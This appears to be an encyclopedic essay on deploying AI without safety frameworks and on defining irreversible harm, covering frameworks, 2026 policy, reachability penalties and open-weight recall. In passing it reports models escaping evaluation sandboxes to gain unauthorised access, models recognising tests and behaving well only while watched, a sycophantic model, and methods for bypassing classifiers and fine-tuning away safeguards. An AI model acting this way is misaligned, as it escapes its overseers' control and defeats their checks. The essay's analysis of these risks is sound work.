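# Rapid AI deployment without safety frameworks, and harms that cannot be reversed

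## What it means to deploy AI without a safety framework

Critics of the AI industry use the phrase "rapid AI deployment without safety frameworks" to describe how companies and governments put powerful AI systems to use before anyone has settled which risks are too large, how to test for them, and who can stop a release. The critics argue that some of the resulting harms will be irreversible. If they are right, the usual way of governing a new technology, letting it spread and correcting mistakes afterwards, will fail for those harms.

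In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, David Janků warned that premature deployment could lead to "irreversible consequences, fundamentally altering our societal landscape". Wray (2026), an AI governance consultant, made a milder case that November in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*. He argued that safety tends to become urgent only once something has gone wrong, but he opposed restricting AI capabilities across the board. Neither writer shows which harms would be permanent, or why, and the claim can't be tested until its terms are defined.

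Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Adam Conner, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the term a moving benchmark. A model can drop out of the category because better ones appear, but that doesn't make it less dangerous. Conner counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders in the United States, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models.

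### Three forms of deployment

Deployment means putting an AI system to use. A developer can do that inside its own company, as a hosted service for customers, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The form of deployment determines who can observe the system in use and who can withdraw it.

Developers usually deploy a new model internally before any customer uses it. Their staff set it to writing code, running experiments and helping to build its successor. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis suggesting that companies may keep their most advanced systems in-house for extended periods, with expanded permissions and out of regulators' sight. Incidents can occur even earlier, during testing. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,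 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems after reaching the internet from evaluation environments. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar testing incidents.

In a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. It can also widen access in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic first offered it to a handful of partners under Project Glasswing, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

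Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control as soon as they publish the weights. A user can strip out the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. The developer can stop offering the file, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

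### The parts of a safety framework

A safety framework is a set of risk thresholds, tests, safeguards and stop rules that governs whether anyone may build or deploy a system. Each part depends on the ones before it.

A safety framework starts with a risk threshold, a level fixed in advance at which stricter treatment begins. Some thresholds are based on inputs. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Kierans and colleagues explain, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The amount of computation is easy to check but only loosely tied to danger. Other thresholds are based on what a model can do. Anthropic has thresholds for the automation of AI research and for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, and its *Risk Report* (August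 2026) lists changes to both in its contents.

Developers then test whether the model has crossed the threshold. They run capability evaluations, which are standard batteries of tasks, and red teaming, in which people or programs attack the model in search of failures. CFG lists several reasons to doubt the results, which make a passed test less informative than a failed one. Extra tools or further training can bring out abilities that the tested version lacked, and a capable enough model might notice the test and behave well until it ends. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

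If the model crosses the threshold, the developer needs a safeguard to bring the risk back down. One example is a classifier, a second AI system that screens conversations and blocks those about, say, making a pathogen. The developer also needs to test the safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record a February 2026 goal to build an in-house method that finds ways past these classifiers at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it was met. It declared the goal met in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

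The fourth part is the decision to hold back. If the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are not sufficient, someone must have the authority and the duty to stop the release. Otherwise the rest of the framework can document the risk but not prevent the release. Under a company's own framework, this decision belongs to the company, which loses revenue by stopping. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI models with airliners and argues that government should have the power to block a release if independent testing finds unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

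Last, an outside check lets someone other than the developer confirm that the other parts work. These checks vary considerably in depth. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine early versions of their models before public release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic has gone further in one respect. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. In principle, they can see how a model was developed, which a contractor who tests only the finished product cannot. The August risk report also contains a review by Claude, but that does not count as an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

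### Missing, non-binding and lagging frameworks

"Without a safety framework" can mean that no framework exists, that one exists but isn't binding, or that a binding one hasn't kept up with the models. Each problem has a different remedy, so it matters which one a critic means.

Internal deployment in the United States comes closest to having no safety framework at all, at least in federal law. No federal statute requires a company to test a model that only its own staff use, or to report what goes wrong with it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the containment failures of 2026 that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious cases, and more visibility into internal deployments.

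The clearest current example of a framework that exists on paper is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The design is good in that it includes safeguards and an outside check, but the accord creates no legal duty, and Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as industry self-regulation made official. Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as closed.

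Kierans and colleagues argue, however, that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States through negligence law, because courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was customary. They cite a 1932 case in which a court ruled against a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same logic, a court could hold an AI developer to a published standard that it ignored. This argument is weaker for irreversible harm, because a negligence suit comes after the damage and compensates for it with money. The threat of a suit may deter carelessness, but no award can restore what is permanently lost, and some losses would exceed any developer's ability to pay.

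California's SB 53 makes safety frameworks binding but lags behind the technology. Since January 2026, the act has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, which gives it some view of internal deployment. Developers still choose their own thresholds. Anthropic supported the act, along with the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, reasoning that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and that disclosure would provide evidence for better-targeted laws. By June 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considered that stage over. He wrote that the risks had arrived and that policymakers' early moves were at least a year behind the technology. He has interests on both sides of the question, since stricter rules would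 bind both Anthropic and its competitors, but his complaint is specific. Under a disclosure law, a developer remains free to release a model even if its disclosures show that the model is dangerous.

### What is in force in late 2026

Official interest in AI risk has sometimes declined. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) notes that the G7's 2025 statement on AI left out the word "safety", Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability. AI companies still do much of the detailed work on frontier risk.

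AI developers often revise their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its framework covers in September 2025. Anthropic first released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) lists revisions that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision can keep a framework up to date as models change quickly, but it can also let a company move a threshold just as a model approaches it. The number of revisions does not show which is happening, but Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons between versions, so outsiders can check.

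The EU AI Act's legal duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories commit to writing and following a safety framework for models with systemic risk.

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed federal agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to select those partners together with officials. The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities,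 so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but mediocre cyber skills could fall outside it. Section 3(c) rules out using the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but according to the Center for American Progress, it made the models unavailable to the public altogether. They returned on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI got the go-ahead for a broad release on 8 July.

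Conner calls this a de facto licensing system. His think tank opposes the administration on most things, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group with very different politics, had reached the same view by the end of June. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that a mandatory scheme would need a statute and that the order invokes none. Both objections concern the arrangement's legal status. There is little dispute that the government held up the leading models of two companies within one month.

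Only a small group knows what the standard is. The administration finished its framework by the August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner listed the models it covers among the open questions. This arrangement is the reverse of the accord, with real power to stop a release but no public text to check its use against. It also does not fit neatly under any of the three meanings of "without a framework".

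### Scoring the company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an outside review, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. Few companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or named a capability level at which they would pause development, so guidance on when to hold back was among the weakest parts of the frameworks.

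The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group that favours strict regulation, assessed company conduct more broadly in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. A panel of independent experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. Both exercises predate the revisions of 2026. Both also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful developer that documents little would score badly, and one that quietly breaks its promises might score fairly well.

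### Why incident counts do not measure harm

A more direct approach would be to count what goes wrong. Documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Wray cites this increase as evidence that safeguards are falling behind.

The 55% increase in documented incidents does not show whether the rate of harm rose or fell. The number of documented incidents is roughly the product of how much people use AI, how many incidents occur per unit of use, and what share of those incidents somebody notices and records. Only the second quantity is a rate of harm. If the recorded share stayed the same and use doubled between the two years, the incident rate fell by about 22%, since 1.55 divided by 2 is 0.78. If use also stayed the same, the rate rose by the full 55%.

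An incident count also doesn't measure severity or whether anyone could repair the damage. A chatbot's embarrassing answer and the theft of a frontier model's weights would each add one to the total. Incidents inside a company enter the record mainly when the company discloses them, as with Anthropic's four cases. Mandatory reporting would improve the record but also raise the count, quite possibly in a year when actual harm fell.

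## When a harm counts as irreversible

In a strict sense every event is irreversible, because nobody can change the past. Cass Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon when he could have worked, and who will never get those hours back. AI deployment causes irreversible harm in this sense, but so does every product launch. In a loose sense almost nothing is irreversible, since people with unlimited time, money and skill could repair or replace most of what they damage, so AI deployment could hardly ever cause irreversible harm.

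A harm is irreversible if no person or organisation with the skill, access and authority needed to repair it can undo it within a stated time, at a stated cost and to a stated degree. Undoing a harm means bringing about the state that would have existed without it, either by repairing the damage or by removing its cause and letting the damage heal.

Researchers often leave such limits out. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined 91 scientific papers that relied on one or both concepts and found that 74.7% gave no definition. Some writing on AI has the same gap. In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) calls a digital action irreversible when its consequences spread through human institutions and nobody can undo them. The examples include a judge who publishes a sentence, a trader who executes a position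 and an oncologist who commits a patient to chemotherapy. But a higher court can quash the sentence and the trader can usually close the position at some loss, while the effects of chemotherapy on the patient may be permanent.

### The four limits

Suppose a factory leaks solvent into the groundwater under a town. If everyone leaves it alone, the water takes 60 years to clear. A treatment plant on the factory's land would make the water safe to drink in eight years for $40 million, though traces of solvent would remain for decades. With ten years, $50 million, safe drinking water as the goal and a national government in charge, the harm is reversible. Tightening any one of those limits changes the verdict:

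| Limit | Original | Changed to | Why the harm is now irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 years | 5 years | The plant needs eight years |
| Budget | $50 million | $20 million | The plant costs $40 million |
| Tolerance for imperfect repair | Water is safe to drink | No trace of solvent | Traces remain for decades |
| Actor | National government | Town council | The council has the money but no right to enter the factory's land |

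The leak is the same in every row, so a claim that it is irreversible is incomplete unless it states the limits used. Anyone who chooses those limits afterwards can determine whether the leak counts as irreversible. The factory's lawyers would prefer a horizon of 60 years, because the water cleans itself in that time at no cost, while a resident aged 70 has good reason to prefer ten years. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential climate studies distinguish an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years from a "political" one of less than a century. For harm to particular people, a sensible upper limit is their own remaining lifetime, because a repair made after they die does not help them.

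Even a successful repair doesn't undo all of the harm. The town still drinks bottled water for eight years, and anyone who fell ill before the discovery may stay ill. Most large harms can be only partly undone, so it's usually more accurate to judge each part separately than to call the whole harm reversible or irreversible.

### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable things

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have one of two concerns. One is lost flexibility. A decision is irreversible in this sense when it closes off later choices, which matters most when better information is coming. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that keeps later choices open. Economists use the related idea of sunk costs, which are costs that can't be recovered. A firm can sell a bond it has bought, but it can't get back what it spent on advertising.

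The other concern is the loss of something irreplaceable. No sum of money can substitute for an extinct species of tiger, because people don't value tigers the way they value money. Sunstein adds that this doesn't make the tiger infinitely valuable, since people will give up only a limited amount to protect unique things. He thinks lost flexibility better describes climate change, while irreplaceability better describes extinction.

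A decision can reduce flexibility without destroying anything irreplaceable, and the reverse is also possible. A company that builds an ordinary warehouse in the wrong town loses flexibility but nothing unique. An archivist who burns the only recording of a folk song destroys something unique, even if no later decision depended on it. The two kinds of loss also support different conclusions. The prospect of losing flexibility can justify paying extra to keep a choice open. On Sunstein's account, irreplaceability doesn't support any particular policy and only rules out treating the loss as one more cost in dollars.

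Sunstein's main warning is that either side of a decision can have irreversible effects. If a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody ever gets the oil on the original schedule. Money spent on cutting emissions often can't be recovered either. So critics who show that fast deployment could do irreversible harm also need to compare that harm with the irreversible losses from delay, in both likelihood and size.

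American courts apply a version of this concept when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until trial. A judge will normally grant one only if the claimant is likely to suffer "irreparable harm" without it. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to presume irreparable harm in every environmental case, but it said that money can seldom make up for environmental injury, and it counted long-lasting damage as irreparable along with permanent damage. In a 1989 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, reasoned that the harm can begin before any damage to the land. Officials who approve a project without studying its effects become reluctant to tear it down once building has started, so the decision can be hard to reverse. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state,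 or if whatever can be done is not enough. The second condition requires someone to judge what is enough, and Sunstein acknowledges that outsiders may never know.

That judgement is partly moral. The philosopher Neil Manson's *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007) examines how writers on sustainable development and the precautionary principle use the word "irreversible". The precautionary principle, in its best-known form, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Manson separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and considers whether each only describes or also evaluates. Ash doesn't turn back into a log, regardless of anyone's values, but a doctor who calls a patient's nerve damage irreversible relies on some idea of healthy function. In the definition above, values enter through the word "harm" and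 the tolerance for imperfect repair. The other limits still have to be chosen, but once they are fixed, whether an actor can meet them is a question of fact.

### Reversibility as a matter of degree

In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, the economist Aviel Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system". Reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, and irreversibility is the absolute end of the scale. Three variables determine where a case falls: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how acceptable a substitute is. A substitute's acceptability depends on whether people care about the function of what was lost or about having that exact thing back. A jeweller can replace a lost wedding ring with one that looks the same, but the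 owner may still regard the original as gone.

These variables correspond closely to the limits on time, budget and tolerance. The actor is an addition, and it is important for AI because often one organisation causes a harm, another suffers it and a third could repair it.

Verbruggen's costs of revoking an action also depend on when it is revoked. A company that leaks a password can change it in minutes if nobody has used it yet. A week later, an intruder may have copied files and created new accounts, and the company would then need a forensic investigation. Calling a harm reversible therefore requires stating when it would be reversed and at what cost.

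A yes-or-no definition is useful because many decisions are themselves yes or no, such as whether a developer should publish a model's weights. But if reversibility is a matter of degree, such a definition loses information. The practical approach is to estimate the time and cost of repair before comparing them with the limits.

### Irreversibility as lost reachability

AI researchers have expressed the idea mathematically so that machines can act on it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) addresses how to stop an AI agent from doing needless damage during a task. An agent that has to cross a room quickly should walk around a vase, even if its instructions don't mention vases. But an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which a ban on all irreversible acts would forbid. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty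 for side effects from the agent's reward, so that the agent weighs those effects against the reward for completing the task.

The penalty depends on reachability, R(x; y), which measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. A trip that takes N steps scores γ^N, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and R(x; y) is the highest average score that any strategy achieves. With γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R(x; y) is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

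Let c be the current state and b the baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing on its last move. If there are n possible states, the relative reachability penalty is

d(c; b) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0),

where the sum runs over every state s. In words, it is the average loss of access to all the states the agent could otherwise have reached.

Suppose an agent is in a room with two vases that it can break but not mend, and γ = 1. There are four possible states: both vases intact, only the left intact, only the right intact, and both broken. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it breaks the left vase, it can reach only two (only the right intact, and both broken), so it has lost two of the four states and the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both at once, it can reach only one state and the penalty is 0.75.

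A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases. An agent that must break at least one vase on its next move then has no reason to spare the other. Krakovna and colleagues found this fault in small simulated grids with every baseline they used, and found that relative reachability avoided it.

Counting states is still a crude way to measure loss. In a room with 100 vases, breaking k of them makes a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the states unreachable. One broken vase scores 0.5, ten score 0.999 and a hundred score almost exactly 1. The measure barely distinguishes ten broken vases from a hundred because it gives every state equal weight. The paper also considers attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could still pursue each of a set of goals and is closer to Sunstein's lost flexibility.

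The discount factor, γ, acts as a time limit, since a lower γ makes the same accident less reversible by this measure. Suppose an agent wipes a database and needs ten steps to restore it. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of the intact database falls from 1 to about 0.35, and with γ = 0.99 it falls only to about 0.90.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. In one of the simulations, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state learns to take the dish off the belt. The agent loses that incentive if it is instead penalized for departures from what would have happened without it. AI harms should likewise be judged against what would have happened without the deployment, including the problems that would have occurred anyway.

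The formal measure is too narrow for a policy debate. It assumes that the agent itself makes the repair perfectly, and the only limit it sets on the repair is the number of steps. A replacement vase counts as a repair only if the designer describes the old vase and the new one as the same state.

### Severe, delayed, locked-in and existential harms

Debates about AI often run irreversible harm together with four neighbouring ideas.

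Severity is the size of a harm, and an irreversible harm can be small. Sunstein's example is the loss of a wisdom tooth. A harm can also be severe but reversible. A cyberattack that stopped a country's card payments for three days could cost billions, yet leave every account intact a month later. Where irreversibility just means permanent damage, Sunstein's view is that it makes a serious harm worse but doesn't make a trivial one important.

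A delayed harm appears long after its cause. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in, a harm that is both delayed and irreversible. A date error that will garble a firm's invoices in 2030 is delayed, but a programmer could correct the software and reissue the invoices in a day. A fatal car crash is irreversible and immediate. Delay is dangerous mainly because the chance of repair may pass before anyone notices the problem. Krakovna and colleagues allow for this by projecting events forward, so their method penalizes an agent as soon as it puts a vase on a moving belt, while the vase is still whole.

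Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it has become too costly for those who could change it. Perrings and Brock, in *Irreversibility in Economics*, distinguish it from two other strands in economics: the opportunities that an investment rules out, and hysteresis, in which a system stays in its new condition after the original push has stopped. Spain's broad railway gauge is a case of lock-in that does little harm. Spain could pay to convert its network, and it built its main high-speed lines to the standard gauge. Extinction is irreversible without lock-in, because it can't be undone at any cost. Lock-in counts as irreversible harm when the state is harmful and leaving it would cost more than the stated budget. That cost can grow as more people adopt a technology.

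An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Such a catastrophe is irreversible by definition, but a harm can be irreversible without being existential. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people. Those deaths were irreversible, but the population recovered. Critics who show that AI will do irreversible harm have therefore not necessarily shown that it threatens humanity's survival.

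### Testing the definition

Four cases illustrate the definition. In each, a harm counts as irreversible if it cannot be repaired within 30 years on the budget of a rich country's government. The repair must restore function, but not necessarily the original object.

If a deleted database has a recent backup, an engineer can restore it in hours, and only the entries made since that backup are at risk. Without a backup, whether the loss can be reversed depends on what the database held. Staff can rebuild a customer list from invoices, emails and bank statements, at some expense, but if the database held the only measurements of an earthquake, no one can take them again. A backup also gives little protection if the intruder who deleted the database can delete the backup too, which is why the definition refers to an actor's access as well as its skill.

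Buhr and colleagues call extinction a categorical case, one where no reversal is possible on any timescale. Even so, part of the loss can count as reversible if we tolerate a substitute for the original species. On Île aux Aigrettes, a small island off Mauritius, conservationists introduced giant tortoises from Aldabra, which now spread the seeds of native trees as the island's extinct tortoises once did. This restored some of the lost function, but nothing for anyone who valued the original species for itself.

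Leaded petrol caused several harms, some more reversible than others. The emissions were reversible in the sense that governments could end them, although this took decades. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Average blood lead in US national health surveys also fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because of the move to unleaded fuel. Damage to children's brains was harder to reverse. Walter Rogan and colleagues reported in 2001 on a trial in which 780 young children with raised blood lead received either succimer, a drug that removes lead from the body, or a placebo. The drug lowered their blood lead, but three years later the treated children did no better on tests of cognition and behaviour. One drug's failure doesn't prove that no treatment could work. Still, no one at the time could undo the harm to those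 children, even though its cause was well understood and its main source could be shut off.

The ozone layer shows that regulation can stop the cause of a harm decades before the harm is repaired. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that destroy ozone. But CFCs already in the air last for decades, and nobody has a practical way to remove them from the stratosphere. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Measured from 1987, the damage is irreversible over 30 years but reversible over 80. The treaty cannot undo any skin cancers caused by the extra ultraviolet light in the meantime.

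That outcome depended on both the chemistry and agreement among the producing countries. If they had failed to agree, no one could have reversed the harm, and the same gases would have done lasting damage on any timescale that matters to people now alive. Anyone who claims that an AI harm is reversible likewise needs to say who would reverse it and whether they would have to act together.

### Definitions in current use

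OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the best-known company definition. It uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already achievable without frontier AI), and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk meets the last criterion if its severe harms are felt at once, or are inevitable because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate". The framework defines severity separately: a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

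A harm can meet this criterion without being irreversible, because the criterion uses the word "or". A sudden harm that engineers could repair within a month would meet it, and so would a slow one that nobody could repair. Only harms that are both slow and repairable fail. The wording does cover delayed harms well, since an outcome can become inevitable before anyone feels it. But "feasible" doesn't specify how long a remedy may take, how much it may cost, or who would carry it out. A tracked category must also meet all five criteria, so a gradual, permanent harm that nobody knows how to measure would not become one.

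This wording may soon change. OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

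OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under this framework, systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, and it does not depend on whether the harm can be reversed.

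The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to Verbruggen's scale. Its safety and security chapter lists features that help a developer decide whether a risk is systemic, including that the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. A harm need not be permanent to meet this description. The code treats it as a contributing feature, so a risk can be systemic without it. Even if its harm could be reversed, the three-day payments outage could qualify under the EU code because of its scale, and it could count as "instantaneous" under OpenAI's criteria if the damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

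## Released models, leaked capabilities and agents that escape control

Some AI harms spread through the technology itself, as when someone misuses a published model or copies a hosted one, or when an AI system goes beyond its assigned task. Whether anyone can repair such a harm depends largely on who controls the copies of the model. A harm counts as irreversible here if nobody can restore the lost function within 30 years on a rich country's budget, the same test already applied to leaded petrol and the ozone layer.

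### Withdrawing a hosted model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the US government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

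Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as narrow and reported that every other model the company tried, including older and smaller ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

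Access to a hosted model can therefore be withdrawn quickly. But a government needs legal authority to compel a developer to withdraw it, and in this case that authority was uncertain. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review treated the export rules as a strained fit. Anthropic complied, but a developer that went to court might have kept its model online longer.

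Withdrawing a model stops new use but doesn't undo earlier use. Fable had been public for three days when it was withdrawn, and anyone who had used it to find a flaw in a bank's software would still have known about the flaw. The bank could have fixed it only after learning about it.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove the capability from the world. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, a determined user had substitutes throughout the 19 days. Work inside the company can also continue. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, an online post, argues that taking a model away from the public slightly speeds up development by freeing resources, but gives no measurement of this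 effect. The partners who had been using Mythos to find and fix security flaws lost access to it for two weeks or more, and they can't get that time back.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself develops open-weight models.

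*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

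A model is almost impossible to recall once many people have copied it, because every copy has to be deleted. Suppose 1,000 people hold a model's weights, and each has a 99% chance of obeying an order to delete them. If they decide independently, the chance that they all obey is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Taking the file off websites makes the model harder to find, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it again.

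When a developer releases a model it can't recall, users can disable the model's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, are separate programs that users can choose not to run. Others are part of the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can remove these by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident.

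Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how much fine-tuning it survives. Developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the same defences, the best resist only several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that survived thousands of steps.

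The most promising alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that safeguards have less knowledge to hide. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of the Casper paper, led a 2025 study that filtered out text related to biological threats. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the filtered model was over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than models with safeguards added after the main training. In OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, however, one attempt at filtering was ineffective.

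An October 2026 paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, disputes what O'Brien's result means. It found that rewriting the internal numbers of an unfiltered model could easily reproduce the same apparent resistance. A one-number model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's output is w·x and w is stored as u/10. The model gives the same answers as before, but each training step on u moves w only a hundredth as far, because the factor of 10 enters once when the computer calculates the step and again when it converts u back to w. The model looks a hundred times harder to retrain although none of its knowledge has been removed, and an attacker who understands the trick can undo it by taking steps a hundred times larger. So the fact that a model takes many steps to retrain doesn't prove that the dangerous knowledge is gone.

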